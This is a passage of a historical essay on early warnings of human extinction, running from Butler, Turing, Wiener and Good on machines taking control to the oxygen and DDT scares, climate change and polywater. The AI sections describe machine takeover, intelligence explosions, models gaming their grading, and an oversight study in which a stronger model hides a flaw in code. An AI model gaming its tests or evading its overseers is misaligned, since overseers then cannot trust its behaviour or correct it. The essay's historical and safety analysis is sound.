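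Butler expected humanity to survive dominance by machines. Humans would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off than before. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. If humanity died out, he wrote, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in the country died and all contact with foreign countries stopped. This would change if machines could reproduce without human help, but he thought that prospect was very remote.

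Butler ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He can hardly have meant this literally, since he had just predicted that machines would keep people in comfort, as people keep livestock. But his point that machines depend on people is an obstacle to any claim that machines will cause human extinction. Machines that killed everyone would soon stop working unless they could run the mines, power stations and factories by themselves. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how machines could do without people, or why they would kill everyone even if the machines would then stop working.

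### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s and broken German codes during the war, took up Butler's idea in two BBC radio talks in 1951. He gave one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from Manchester in which a panel responded to a guest speaker.

Turing asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He said intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do just trying to understand the machines. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would never die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. "At some stage", he said, people should expect them "to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which grew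 out of the letter to *The Press*. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the main passages of both talks.

That "therefore" skips a step, because a machine might win every argument and still control nothing if people kept charge of its electricity and of everything it could act on. Turing acknowledged this in his other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on 15 May. He said people might be able to keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, but said it was much closer and would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, if it came at all.

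Turing described a loss of control in one passage and a loss of rank in the other, and mentioned no deaths in either. It isn't clear that he minded either prospect. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* presents the remark about pigs and rats as a dry joke at the expense of newspapers that had called his ideas "horrific". Gonçalves reads both talks as satire with a serious purpose. He points out that Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951 and had real opponents, such as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who thought the idea of thinking machines eroded religious belief. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing believed such machines were coming and rather looked forward to seeing them humble powerful intellectuals.

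Gonçalves is more convincing, since few people repeat something for five years if they mean it only as a joke. But if Gonçalves is right, Turing fits awkwardly among the concerned scientists, because he told the public what he thought might happen without asking anyone to prevent it.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted people to be careful with thinking machines. During the Second World War he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically, and in 1948 he gave the name *cybernetics* to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured on the dangers at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version in May 1960.

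In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that machines could be dangerous because they act faster than people, even if they never became cleverer. People can probably work out eventually why a machine did what it did, but if that takes longer than the action itself, the explanation comes too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

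Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces captured and freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that would have best matched the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of practice, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. He took this as proof that a machine can escape its designer's effective control, although the programs still played the endgame clumsily and were useless for anything except checkers.

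A fast machine is dangerous only if it does something people don't want, and Wiener thought this would happen easily because machines carry out instructions literally. If the owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as many bottles as possible, he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a magic charm for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in an accident at work. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

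The argument depends on the machine being both fast and given the wrong purpose, because people could stop a slow machine when it started to go wrong and wouldn't need to stop one with the right purpose. Wiener also explained that Turing's power switch might not help, because the operator has to know when to use it. People with ataxia, a nervous disorder, may have good muscles and still be unable to stand because they get no information about the position of their limbs. An operator who can't follow what a machine is doing similarly lacks the information needed to decide when to turn it off.

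Wiener came closest to writing about extinction when he turned to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably have left humanity "already wiped out". The machines would have to practise on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points but sacrifice "national survival". The machine would only start the war, so whether everyone died would depend on the war's effects. Later estimates suggest that worldwide fallout alone would leave most of humanity alive.

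An incident in 1983 came uncomfortably close to what Wiener described, although the system involved wasn't a learning machine. A Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023), a *New Statesman* essay on AI, overstates his role by crediting him with stopping a nuclear war, since his job was to report to superiors who might have doubted the warning themselves. But Petrov had a few minutes to distrust the computer, and Wiener feared that people would build machines that left them no such time.

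### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program of the time, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the excerpt given in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that unless it malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

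This is a fair answer to part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer", but he did not explain how a checkers program might develop a wish to dominate anyone.

The argument about purposes, by contrast, doesn't require the machine to have a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following his instructions, and the monkey's paw grants exactly the wish it was given. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can cause this kind of trouble, since a program can follow its rules faithfully to a step that the programmer never thought of. Samuel knew this from experience. In 1959 he had reported that his program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it, even though everything it did followed from what he had put in.

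Wiener began his article with the slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. He objected to the conclusion people drew from it, that they could always step in and change the machine's course. Samuel defended the slogan, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable verdict on the computers of 1981. In the same comments, though, Samuel quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener accepted Samuel's main point eight years before Samuel made it, writing that the danger from machines came not from "an independent will" but from "our own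 stupidities and shortcomings".

### Good's intelligence explosion

Neither man considered at length what would happen if machines took over designing machines, but the statistician Irving John Good did. He had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and the two had talked about intelligent machines over games of chess. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

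1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

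The film-maker James Barrat wrote a book about Good's idea. In an extract from it, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he complains that people who quote Good's argument usually leave out the condition at the end. Gray leaves it out in his review of the book.

Good still had to show that anyone could build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that making a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it was easier to make a man in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good doesn't explain in the passage Barrat quotes why doubling the cost would be enough.

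Good's step from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion is harder to justify than his word "unquestionably" implies. An ultraintelligent machine by definition designs better than people do, but this doesn't mean it can keep producing machines better than itself, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. As in a chain reaction, the outcome depends on *k*, which here is the size of each improvement relative to the one before. If the first improvement adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence and *k* is 0.9, the total gain never exceeds 100 points. If *k* is above one, there is no limit. Good had no value for *k*, just as Aston had none when he worried about exploding hydrogen.

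Somebody also has to manufacture a design, so Butler's point about machines' dependence on people still applied. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, however, Good (1962) expected the main machines to design "low-grade robots" efficient enough to put people out of work, according to Barrat's quotation from the chapter. Such robots might eventually replace the human engineers on whom Butler's machines relied.

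Good's condition that the machine be docile relied on asking the machine itself how to control it. But if it were docile enough to answer honestly and completely, people would already have solved most of the problem, and otherwise they would have no reason to trust its answer.

### Why Good thought survival depended on it

Good said little about why he thought humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive. He wrote in the 1965 paper that the machines would create social problems but might solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". In 1962 he had written that they would have to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment they would cause by eliminating disease and doing people's jobs.

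Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, and that his wartime work had shown him machines helping to save a country. Gray suggests something similar but mistakenly says Good watched "the Enigma machine" save civilisation. Enigma was the German cipher machine that the codebreakers were trying to defeat. Barrat's explanation is an inference, but it is plausible, and Good later described the sentence about survival as his words "during the Cold War". Good's claim would need evidence that humanity was likely to die out without the machine and that the machine would prevent this. His remarks about microbes and unemployment don't establish either point.

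By 1998 he apparently believed nearly the opposite. That year the computer society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave him an award and asked him for a biographical note, which he wrote in the third person. In it he quoted his sentence about the survival of man and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition meant that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he called people lemmings.

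The evidence for this comes from a single note, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009, and Barrat published the passage in his 2013 book. Gray repeats it from the book, so his account isn't independent evidence. He also says that Good changed his mind because self-improving machines would rewrite the rules meant to keep them friendly, but the passage Barrat quotes doesn't mention this. Before she went to look for the papers, Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, which partly supports the note. Barrat quotes the note directly, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

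By 1998 Good had come to suspect that human extinction was the more likely outcome of an intelligence explosion, but he had thought it possible for almost forty years. Muehlhauser (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, traces Good's idea of the explosion back to 1959. Good wrote then that it might lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

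The reason Good gave, international competition, is social rather than technical. Even if someone knew how to make a docile machine, a country afraid of falling behind might not wait for it. By Muehlhauser's account, the novelist Dennis Feltham Jones had already used this plot in *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines takes control of the planet. Good's note doesn't explain how people would die, though, and a machine could take control without killing them.

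### Nothing to calculate

Nobody who wrote about thinking machines had anything like Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's way to calculate whether a nuclear reaction in the air would die out. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on machine intelligence, let alone on what it would lead to. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI could endanger humanity, quotes his remark and calls most thinking on the subject before the turn of the millennium "extremely speculative".

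There was also no machine to examine. The best available evidence came from games, and it showed progress rather than danger. In 1960 Wiener's friends expected a computer to play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years, and a machine called Belle did so in 1983, near the end of that range. Their forecast was right about chess, but it gave no evidence about whether a cleverer machine would obey its owners.

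Where the physicists lacked a measurement for nitrogen, they could also partly guard against error by assuming something close to the worst possible value. No comparable worst case existed for machines. An alarmed writer could suppose that a future machine would be able to do anything, a sceptic could suppose that it would remain an obedient tool, and there was no way to measure who was nearer the truth. Nitrogen also stays the same, so a good calculation about the air from 1946 still holds, whereas a careful demonstration that Samuel's checkers program was harmless would not have shown whether the next program was.

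Wiener's argument was stronger as advice than as a prediction. He could show that people should check a machine's purpose before starting something they couldn't stop, which is sensible whatever the odds of disaster. But neither he nor Samuel could show how likely it was. Readers mostly encountered the question through stories. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (*Fortune*, 1964) introduced it to businessmen with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, beside a photograph of Samuel playing checkers against an IBM computer.

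### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

Now that researchers have very capable machines to study, some are much more alarmed than Turing or Wiener were. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His reason is close to Wiener's. Training rewards systems for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano was speaking of takeover, which Butler's domesticated humans survived, so extinction would need a further argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a takeover would happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people would want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before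 giving it power over anything important, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage. This is a better answer to Wiener than Samuel's, but it requires companies to be patient. It also assumes that a system's behaviour in tests predicts what it will do when more is at stake, which would not hold for a system that had learned to game its tests.

Max Tegmark wants to replace such arguments with a number, the Compton constant. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and his students at MIT measured how well weaker language models could supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a test in which the stronger model hides a flaw in code. They rated the models much as chess players are rated, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. With a 400-point gap, they estimated that their best chain of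 supervisors would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate and 10 per cent in the coding test. Tegmark put the constant, the chance that a race to build such systems would end in loss of control, at more than 90 per cent. Unlike Good, his group had measurements, but these games are very different from controlling the world, and the 90 per cent figure depends on untested assumptions about that difference. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and got similar answers, governments would agree on safety rules. The companies would first have to agree on what to measure, as Bethe and Teller already did in 1946 when they used cross sections.

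## Pesticides, fuel burning and the world's oxygen

Pollution was easier to study than thinking machines because it was already happening and chemists could measure it. Between 1948 and 1971, several biologists and conservationists warned that people were ruining the conditions they needed to live. Most of these warnings were too general to test, but the fear that pesticides and fuel burning would leave the world short of oxygen was specific enough for a geochemist to answer in two pages.

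### Soil, population and chemicals

In 1948 the American conservationists William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn published the popular books *Road to Survival* and *Our Plundered Planet*, respectively. Both men thought that growing populations were wearing out the soil that fed them. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, count the books among the earliest general studies of how humanity might go extinct or civilisation might collapse. Soil erosion is a much more plausible cause of collapse than of extinction, because as harvests shrink and people starve, the survivors need less food, and the pressure on the soil eases long before everyone dies.

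Beard and Torres add that the books were "dripping with racial prejudice" and with colonial concern for the survival of the West. Vogt went furthest, treating high death rates in Asia as a useful check on population. He wrote that a lower death rate would be a tragedy for China, so the "survival" in his title can't have meant everyone's survival.

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and nature writer, made a far more careful case in *Silent Spring* (1962). She called DDT and other synthetic pesticides "biocides" because they kill much more than pests. DDT breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat, so it builds up in animals that eat other animals. It also travels far from where it is sprayed. *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), by the President's Science Advisory Committee, reported that even Antarctic penguins and Arctic snowy owls had pesticides in their bodies.

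Carson called the contamination of the environment the central problem of the age, "along with the possibility of the extinction of mankind by nuclear war". In that sentence she linked extinction only to nuclear war, not to chemicals. She feared that chemicals could enter the cells that become eggs and sperm and damage "the very material of heredity". Muller had said much the same about radiation, but nobody had figures for pesticides to compare with the geneticists' estimates for fallout.

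### DDT and plankton

In March 1968 Charles Wurster, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, published a short paper in *Science* about DDT and *phytoplankton*, the microscopic drifting algae that do nearly all the photosynthesis in the sea. The year before, he had helped found the Environmental Defense Fund, which fought DDT in the courts.

He grew four species of algae, each from a different major class, including a diatom, which has a glassy shell. He also tested wild plankton from Woods Hole in Massachusetts. He exposed the algae to DDT for about a day and measured how much radioactive carbon they took up, since algae absorb less carbon when they photosynthesise less. Photosynthesis fell in all four species and in the wild plankton, at concentrations as low as a few parts per billion. DDT harmed the diatoms more when there were fewer of them in the water, presumably because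 each cell then absorbed more of it.

Water can dissolve only a few parts per billion of DDT, and the open sea contained far less. A one-day experiment in a flask is also weak evidence of what happens in an ocean over several years. But DDT had already spread around the world, and almost everything else in the sea depends on phytoplankton for food, so the result justified further research.

In January 1968, *Newsweek* reported that LaMont Cole, an ecologist at Cornell University, had asked a national meeting of scientists whether people were destroying the natural supply of oxygen (All Our Yesterdays, *LaMont Cole to AAAS about running outta oxygen, build-up of C02 etc*, 2024). He pointed out that people were burning more and more fuel, and that American suburbs covered another million acres of forest and grassland every year. Neither would have reduced oxygen to dangerous levels soon. Wurster's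 experiment, published a few weeks later, suggested that a much faster change might happen in the sea.

Cole (1971), in *A Rage for Survival*, wrote that marine diatoms produced about 70 per cent of the oxygen made each year. He had calculated that in 1966 plants in the continental United States produced not quite 60 per cent of the oxygen needed to burn the country's fuel, and he concluded that Americans depended on oxygen from elsewhere, mostly from the Pacific. People had released more than half a million man-made substances and were adding 400 to 500 a year, but hardly any had been tested on diatoms. DDT seemed able to suppress photosynthesis, and Cole was even more afraid of weedkillers, which chemists design to poison plants. He warned that people "would start running out of oxygen" if they accidentally killed enough diatoms, or enough of the organisms that supply diatoms with usable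 nitrogen.

A shortage of oxygen would reach everywhere, unlike patchy fallout, because winds mix the air thoroughly. Cole therefore didn't need a separate argument that the last survivors would die, though he still had to show that the oxygen would run out.

Journalists repeated parts of the argument as fact. Time's *Fighting to Save the Earth from Man* repeated the 70 per cent figure and said that if the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, had leaked herbicides instead of oil, the spill would have wiped out all the plankton in the North Sea. The magazine called Cole a "charter member of the doomsday school", although he told it that recent progress might make him "a little optimistic" if he wasn't careful.

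Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, used Wurster's result in "Eco-Catastrophe!", which he published in the magazine *Ramparts* in 1969. "Eco-Catastrophe!" is written as a history from the near future, in which the ocean dies in the summer of 1979, and it treats the discovery about DDT and photosynthesis as an early sign of the disaster. The harm comes mainly from hunger, as countries that depend on seafood begin to starve and go to war. The article was a scenario rather than a forecast, and the danger it described was much more plausible than suffocation, because life in the sea would run out of food long before the air ran out of oxygen.

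He was less guarded in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne. They warned that "hundreds of millions" of people would starve to death. Famines have since killed millions, but far fewer than the Ehrlichs predicted, largely because harvests grew faster than the population. Even the deaths they predicted would have left most of the world's population, then about 3.5 billion, alive.

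### Broecker's answer

On 26 June 1970, Wallace Broecker, a geochemist at Columbia University, replied to the oxygen scare with a paper in *Science* called "Man's Oxygen Reserves". Cole had asked how fast plants make oxygen, but Broecker asked how much already existed and how much of it people could use up.

Living things use oxygen about as fast as plants make it. In *Et tu, O2?*, a later essay for general readers, Broecker explains that ants, termites, bacteria and fungi consume nearly all the oxygen that tropical forests produce, as they eat what the forests grow. Much the same happens to the oxygen that algae make in the sea. A little oxygen is left over only when dead plants or algae are buried in swamps or on the sea floor, where nothing can eat them. The oxygen in the air has built up this way over an immense time.

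Cole's calculation for the United States therefore compared the oxygen that plants made with the oxygen that fuel burning used, but left out the oxygen used by everything that eats plants or rots them. If he had included it, he would have found that both the country and the Pacific produced almost no net oxygen. Americans were using oxygen from an enormous old stock and didn't depend on each year's diatoms for it.

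The size of that stock makes it possible to calculate the worst that fuel burning could do. Chemists count molecules in moles (about 6 × 10²³ molecules each), and a petamole is 10¹⁵ moles. According to Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, the air contains 37,125 petamoles of oxygen. The amount that burning uses is

oxygen used (moles) = carbon burned (grams) ÷ 12 × 1.4

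because a mole of carbon weighs 12 grams, and fossil fuels use about 1.4 molecules of oxygen for each atom of carbon. The ratio is higher than one mainly because fuels also contain hydrogen, which combines with oxygen to make water.

Keeling and colleagues use an estimate of 5,000 billion tonnes for all the carbon in fossil fuels that people might ever extract, including undiscovered deposits. That is 5 × 10¹⁸ grams, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ moles. At 1.4 moles of oxygen per mole of carbon, burning it all would use 580 petamoles of oxygen, which is 1.6 per cent of the stock. The same formula works for the smaller quantities the President's advisers listed in 1965.

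| What uses the oxygen | Oxygen used (petamoles) | Share of the oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned from 1860 to 1959 | 10 | 0.03 per cent |
| All recoverable fuel, as estimated in 1965 | 250 | 0.7 per cent |
| Decay of all the world's vegetation, soil carbon and permafrost | 435 | 1.2 per cent |
| All fossil fuel that people might ever extract | 580 | 1.6 per cent |

Burning all fossil fuel and letting all organic matter on land rot would use 2.7 per cent of the world's oxygen. In 1970 Broecker estimated that burning all known fuel reserves would use less than 3 per cent, so his answer still holds after half a century of new estimates.

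A 1.6 per cent loss of oxygen would affect a person at sea level about as much as moving 130 metres higher. People live permanently at altitudes of around 5,000 metres, where each breath contains roughly half as much oxygen as at sea level. To make the world that short of oxygen, people would have to burn about thirty times as much fossil fuel as they could ever extract.

### What the measurements found

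Lester Machta, of the US government's weather service, and Ernest Hughes, of the National Bureau of Standards, published measurements in the same issue of *Science* as Broecker's paper. They had sampled clean air between 1967 and 1970, mostly over the oceans, and found that oxygen made up 20.946 per cent of dry air almost everywhere. They found no change since 1910 larger than the measurement uncertainty.

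By itself, this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fuel burned between 1860 and 1959 should have lowered oxygen's share of the atmosphere by only about 0.006 percentage points. A change that small would have been hard to detect against the rougher measurements of 1910. Machta and Hughes could rule out a large unnoticed loss, but they couldn't tell whether oxygen was falling slowly. Broecker's arithmetic gave a reason to expect the fall to stay small.

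In the late 1980s Ralph Keeling developed a method precise enough to measure changes in atmospheric oxygen, and the measurements show that it is falling. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Scripps O2 Program that Keeling directs in California, reports that the air at La Jolla lost 0.032 per cent of its oxygen between January 1992 and January 2009. Fuel burning alone would have caused a slightly larger loss, so the world's plants must have grown faster than they decayed, despite deforestation. The group still refers worried readers to Broecker's 1970 paper.

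Keeling and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere lost 48 petamoles of oxygen, or 0.13 per cent, from before the industrial revolution to 2018. In the scenarios they modelled, they expect a loss of at most about 0.8 per cent by 2300. A fairly strong storm passing overhead also reduces the oxygen in each breath by about 0.8 per cent, because it lowers the air pressure.

The old fear has returned at least once. In 2015 Livina and colleagues fitted a curve to recent oxygen measurements and extended it into the future, which gave much larger projected losses. In 2017 other researchers used those projections to consider how an oxygen shortage might affect people, with outcomes from mild altitude sickness to extinction. Keeling and colleagues reject the projections because the curve falls ever faster, which would require an unlimited supply of fuel.

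### If photosynthesis stopped

Cole's worst case was the death of plankton rather than the burning of fuel, which raises the question of how long the oxygen would last if all photosynthesis stopped, on land and at sea.

According to Broecker, plants and algae would take about 2,000 years at the present rate to produce as much oxygen as the air contains, and animals and microbes use it nearly as fast. If photosynthesis stopped, animals and microbes would run out of food long before they used up the oxygen. Keeling and colleagues calculate that the decay of everything in vegetation and soils, including permafrost, would lower oxygen by 1.2 per cent. That would take a little over twenty years at the present rate of consumption, but much longer in practice because wood and frozen soil rot slowly. After that, oxygen would be lost mainly through the weathering of rocks, which takes millions of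 years to make much difference.

Human breathing has little effect on the world's oxygen supply. Eight billion people, each using about 550 litres of oxygen a day, would take roughly half a million years to use it up.

If photosynthesis stopped, everyone would certainly starve. Stored food would last a few years at most, and when the last people died, the air would still be almost as good to breathe as it is today. If only the marine algae died, fisheries would collapse and many people who depend on them would go hungry, but crops on land, which provide nearly all of humanity's calories, would keep growing.

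Cole cited Lake Erie as proof that people could carelessly block the oxygen cycle. Lakes do run short of oxygen, because a litre of water holds only about a thirtieth as much as a litre of air. When sewage and fertiliser make algae bloom, bacteria feeding on the dead algae can use up the oxygen within weeks. Fish in a polluted lake can therefore suffocate because they lack the large reserve of oxygen that people on land have.

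Broecker's essay also describes eight volunteers who did run short of oxygen. In the early 1990s they lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona with its own farm, forest and small sea. Its builders had put so much humus in the soil that bacteria used about 30 per cent more oxygen each day than the young plants produced. After sixteen months oxygen had fallen from 21 to 14 per cent of the air, and the managers had to bring in tankers of liquid oxygen. In one year the plants inside could have produced as much oxygen as the building's air contained. The Earth's plants would need 2,000 years to produce as much as the atmosphere contains, so a similar imbalance would have taken far longer to matter outside.

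### What DDT did

Wurster's experimental results still held after Cole's argument failed, but their interpretation changed. In 1975 Nicholas Fisher reassessed the evidence in *Chlorinated hydrocarbon pollutants and photosynthesis of marine phytoplankton*. He concluded that DDT and PCBs, a related group of industrial chemicals, make algae divide more slowly but don't reduce how much photosynthesis each cell can do. A treated flask takes up less carbon because it ends up with fewer cells. He thought the pollutants would probably not reduce total photosynthesis in the sea, but might change which algae live there and so harm the animals that eat them.

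Wurster and two colleagues had already shown how that could happen, in *Polychlorinated biphenyls and DDT alter species composition in mixed cultures of algae* (1972). They grew a diatom sensitive to the chemicals alongside a resistant green alga. In clean water the diatom grew faster and took over. With DDT or PCBs in the water it lost much of its lead, even at concentrations that had no visible effect on it when grown alone. A pollutant could alter life in the sea at levels that would show no effect in a test like Wurster's first one. This competition also helps explain why total photosynthesis would hold up, since resistant algae can use the light and nutrients that sensitive ones leave behind.

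The clearest damage was to birds, and it justified Carson's warning about wildlife even without a threat to human survival. DDT breaks down in the bodies of birds of prey into a substance that thins their eggshells, so the eggs break before they hatch, and peregrine falcons disappeared from the eastern United States. The American government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and peregrines and bald eagles have since recovered.

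### The carbon dioxide experiment

Burning fuel also adds carbon dioxide to the air, which in 1950 contained about 700 times as much oxygen as carbon dioxide. By the 1965 estimate, burning all recoverable fuel would use less than 1 per cent of the oxygen but release more than three times as much carbon dioxide as the air already held. People can change the amount of a scarce gas much more easily than that of an abundant one. Ozone is also scarce, which is why chemicals that destroy it were a more serious threat than anything Cole had suggested.

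Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off, so more of it makes the Earth warmer. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked this out in 1896. He later told general readers that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 4°C, according to Beard and Bronson, but he thought industry would need centuries to make a noticeable difference.

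In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess wrote that humanity was carrying out "a large scale geophysical experiment" by taking carbon that had accumulated in rocks over hundreds of millions of years and returning it to the air. They sounded more curious than afraid, though people often quote the line as a warning. They expected the sea to absorb most of the carbon dioxide, and hoped that good records of the experiment would teach scientists much about weather and climate.

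Revelle sounded more worried in 1965, when he chaired the group that wrote a warning about carbon dioxide from burning fuel for the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members included Broecker, who later dismissed the oxygen scare, and Ralph Keeling's father, Charles, whose instruments in Hawaii and at the South Pole had recorded a 1.36 per cent rise in carbon dioxide between 1958 and 1963. About half of the carbon dioxide people released was staying in the air.

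The group expected carbon dioxide to be about 25 per cent above its nineteenth-century level by 2000. Using the work of the physicist Fritz Möller, it estimated that such a rise would warm the world by between 0.6°C and 4°C, depending on how much extra water vapour the warmer air held, but it thought his method probably overestimated the warming. By 2000 carbon dioxide had risen by nearly 30 per cent, and the world had warmed by roughly 0.7°C. The forecast was good, though the temperature range was so wide that the actual warming was likely to fall within it.

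Revelle's group also considered a sudden melting of the Antarctic ice, which some people feared. It calculated that even with a great deal of extra heat, the ice would take at least 400 years to melt, and perhaps 4,000. It thought the melting would raise the sea by 400 feet, about twice the modern figure. The group said the likely changes in climate could be "deleterious from the point of view of human beings", but never mentioned extinction. It suggested looking into spreading small reflecting particles over the sea, at a cost of about $500 million a year, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

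When plankton die and sink, they carry carbon into the deep ocean. In the same account, the group estimated that if this stopped, carbon dioxide in the air would eventually rise fivefold. Later models give a much smaller but still large rise. If people had killed the plankton, as Cole feared, the change in carbon dioxide would have mattered far more to them than the change in oxygen.

### Extreme warming

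Climate change has become the most serious of the dangers these scientists discussed, and researchers disagree about whether it could end humanity. Keeling and colleagues model a high-emissions future in which warming peaks at 5.2°C and carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million, more than four times its preindustrial level. They say that such extreme fuel use would bring catastrophic climate changes. They also point out that RCP8.5, a similar and widely used scenario, is improbable because it assumes that the world will burn five times as much coal by 2100.

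Extinction would require much more than this. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that warming of 11 to 12°C would at times make the places where most people now live too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors. Cooler regions would remain, so heat alone would probably not kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed that climate change had about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, though such a catastrophe need not mean extinction. *The Lancet*'s commission listed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as its two extinction threats and did not include climate change.

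Beard and Bronson are more pessimistic, and consider climate change and nuclear war comparable in both the severity and the likelihood of the catastrophe they could cause. This is easier to defend for a global catastrophe than for extinction, and they don't separate the two. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had neglected the worst cases, in which warming combines with famine, war and disease. Those cases are much harder to work out than the oxygen supply. Broecker needed to know only how much fuel there was, but deaths from extreme warming would also depend on whether governments kept trading food and stayed at peace.

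## Polywater and recombinant DNA

Around 1970, some scientists worried about two laboratory products that might cause disaster if they escaped even once. Unlike the pollution from burning fuel, these products could make more of themselves. They were polywater, a supposed new form of water, and bacteria carrying *recombinant DNA*, genetic material that biologists have joined together from different organisms.

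### Donahoe's warning

In 1962 Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, reported that pure water in very thin glass tubes could produce a strange second liquid. Boris Deryagin, a much more powerful chemist in Moscow, took over the work. The liquid was thick and oily. According to Slate (2013), it was 40 per cent denser than ordinary water and turned into a brownish glass at about −40°C.

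Deryagin told a conference in Nottingham in 1966 that his liquid might be more stable than ordinary water, as Penny (1990) recounts in *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*. Substances tend to change into their most stable form because the change releases energy, but something may have to start the change. At ordinary pressures diamond is less stable than graphite, yet a diamond can last for billions of years. A small piece of the stable form can sometimes act as a seed that other molecules attach to. If Deryagin was right, a drop of his liquid might convert any water it touched.

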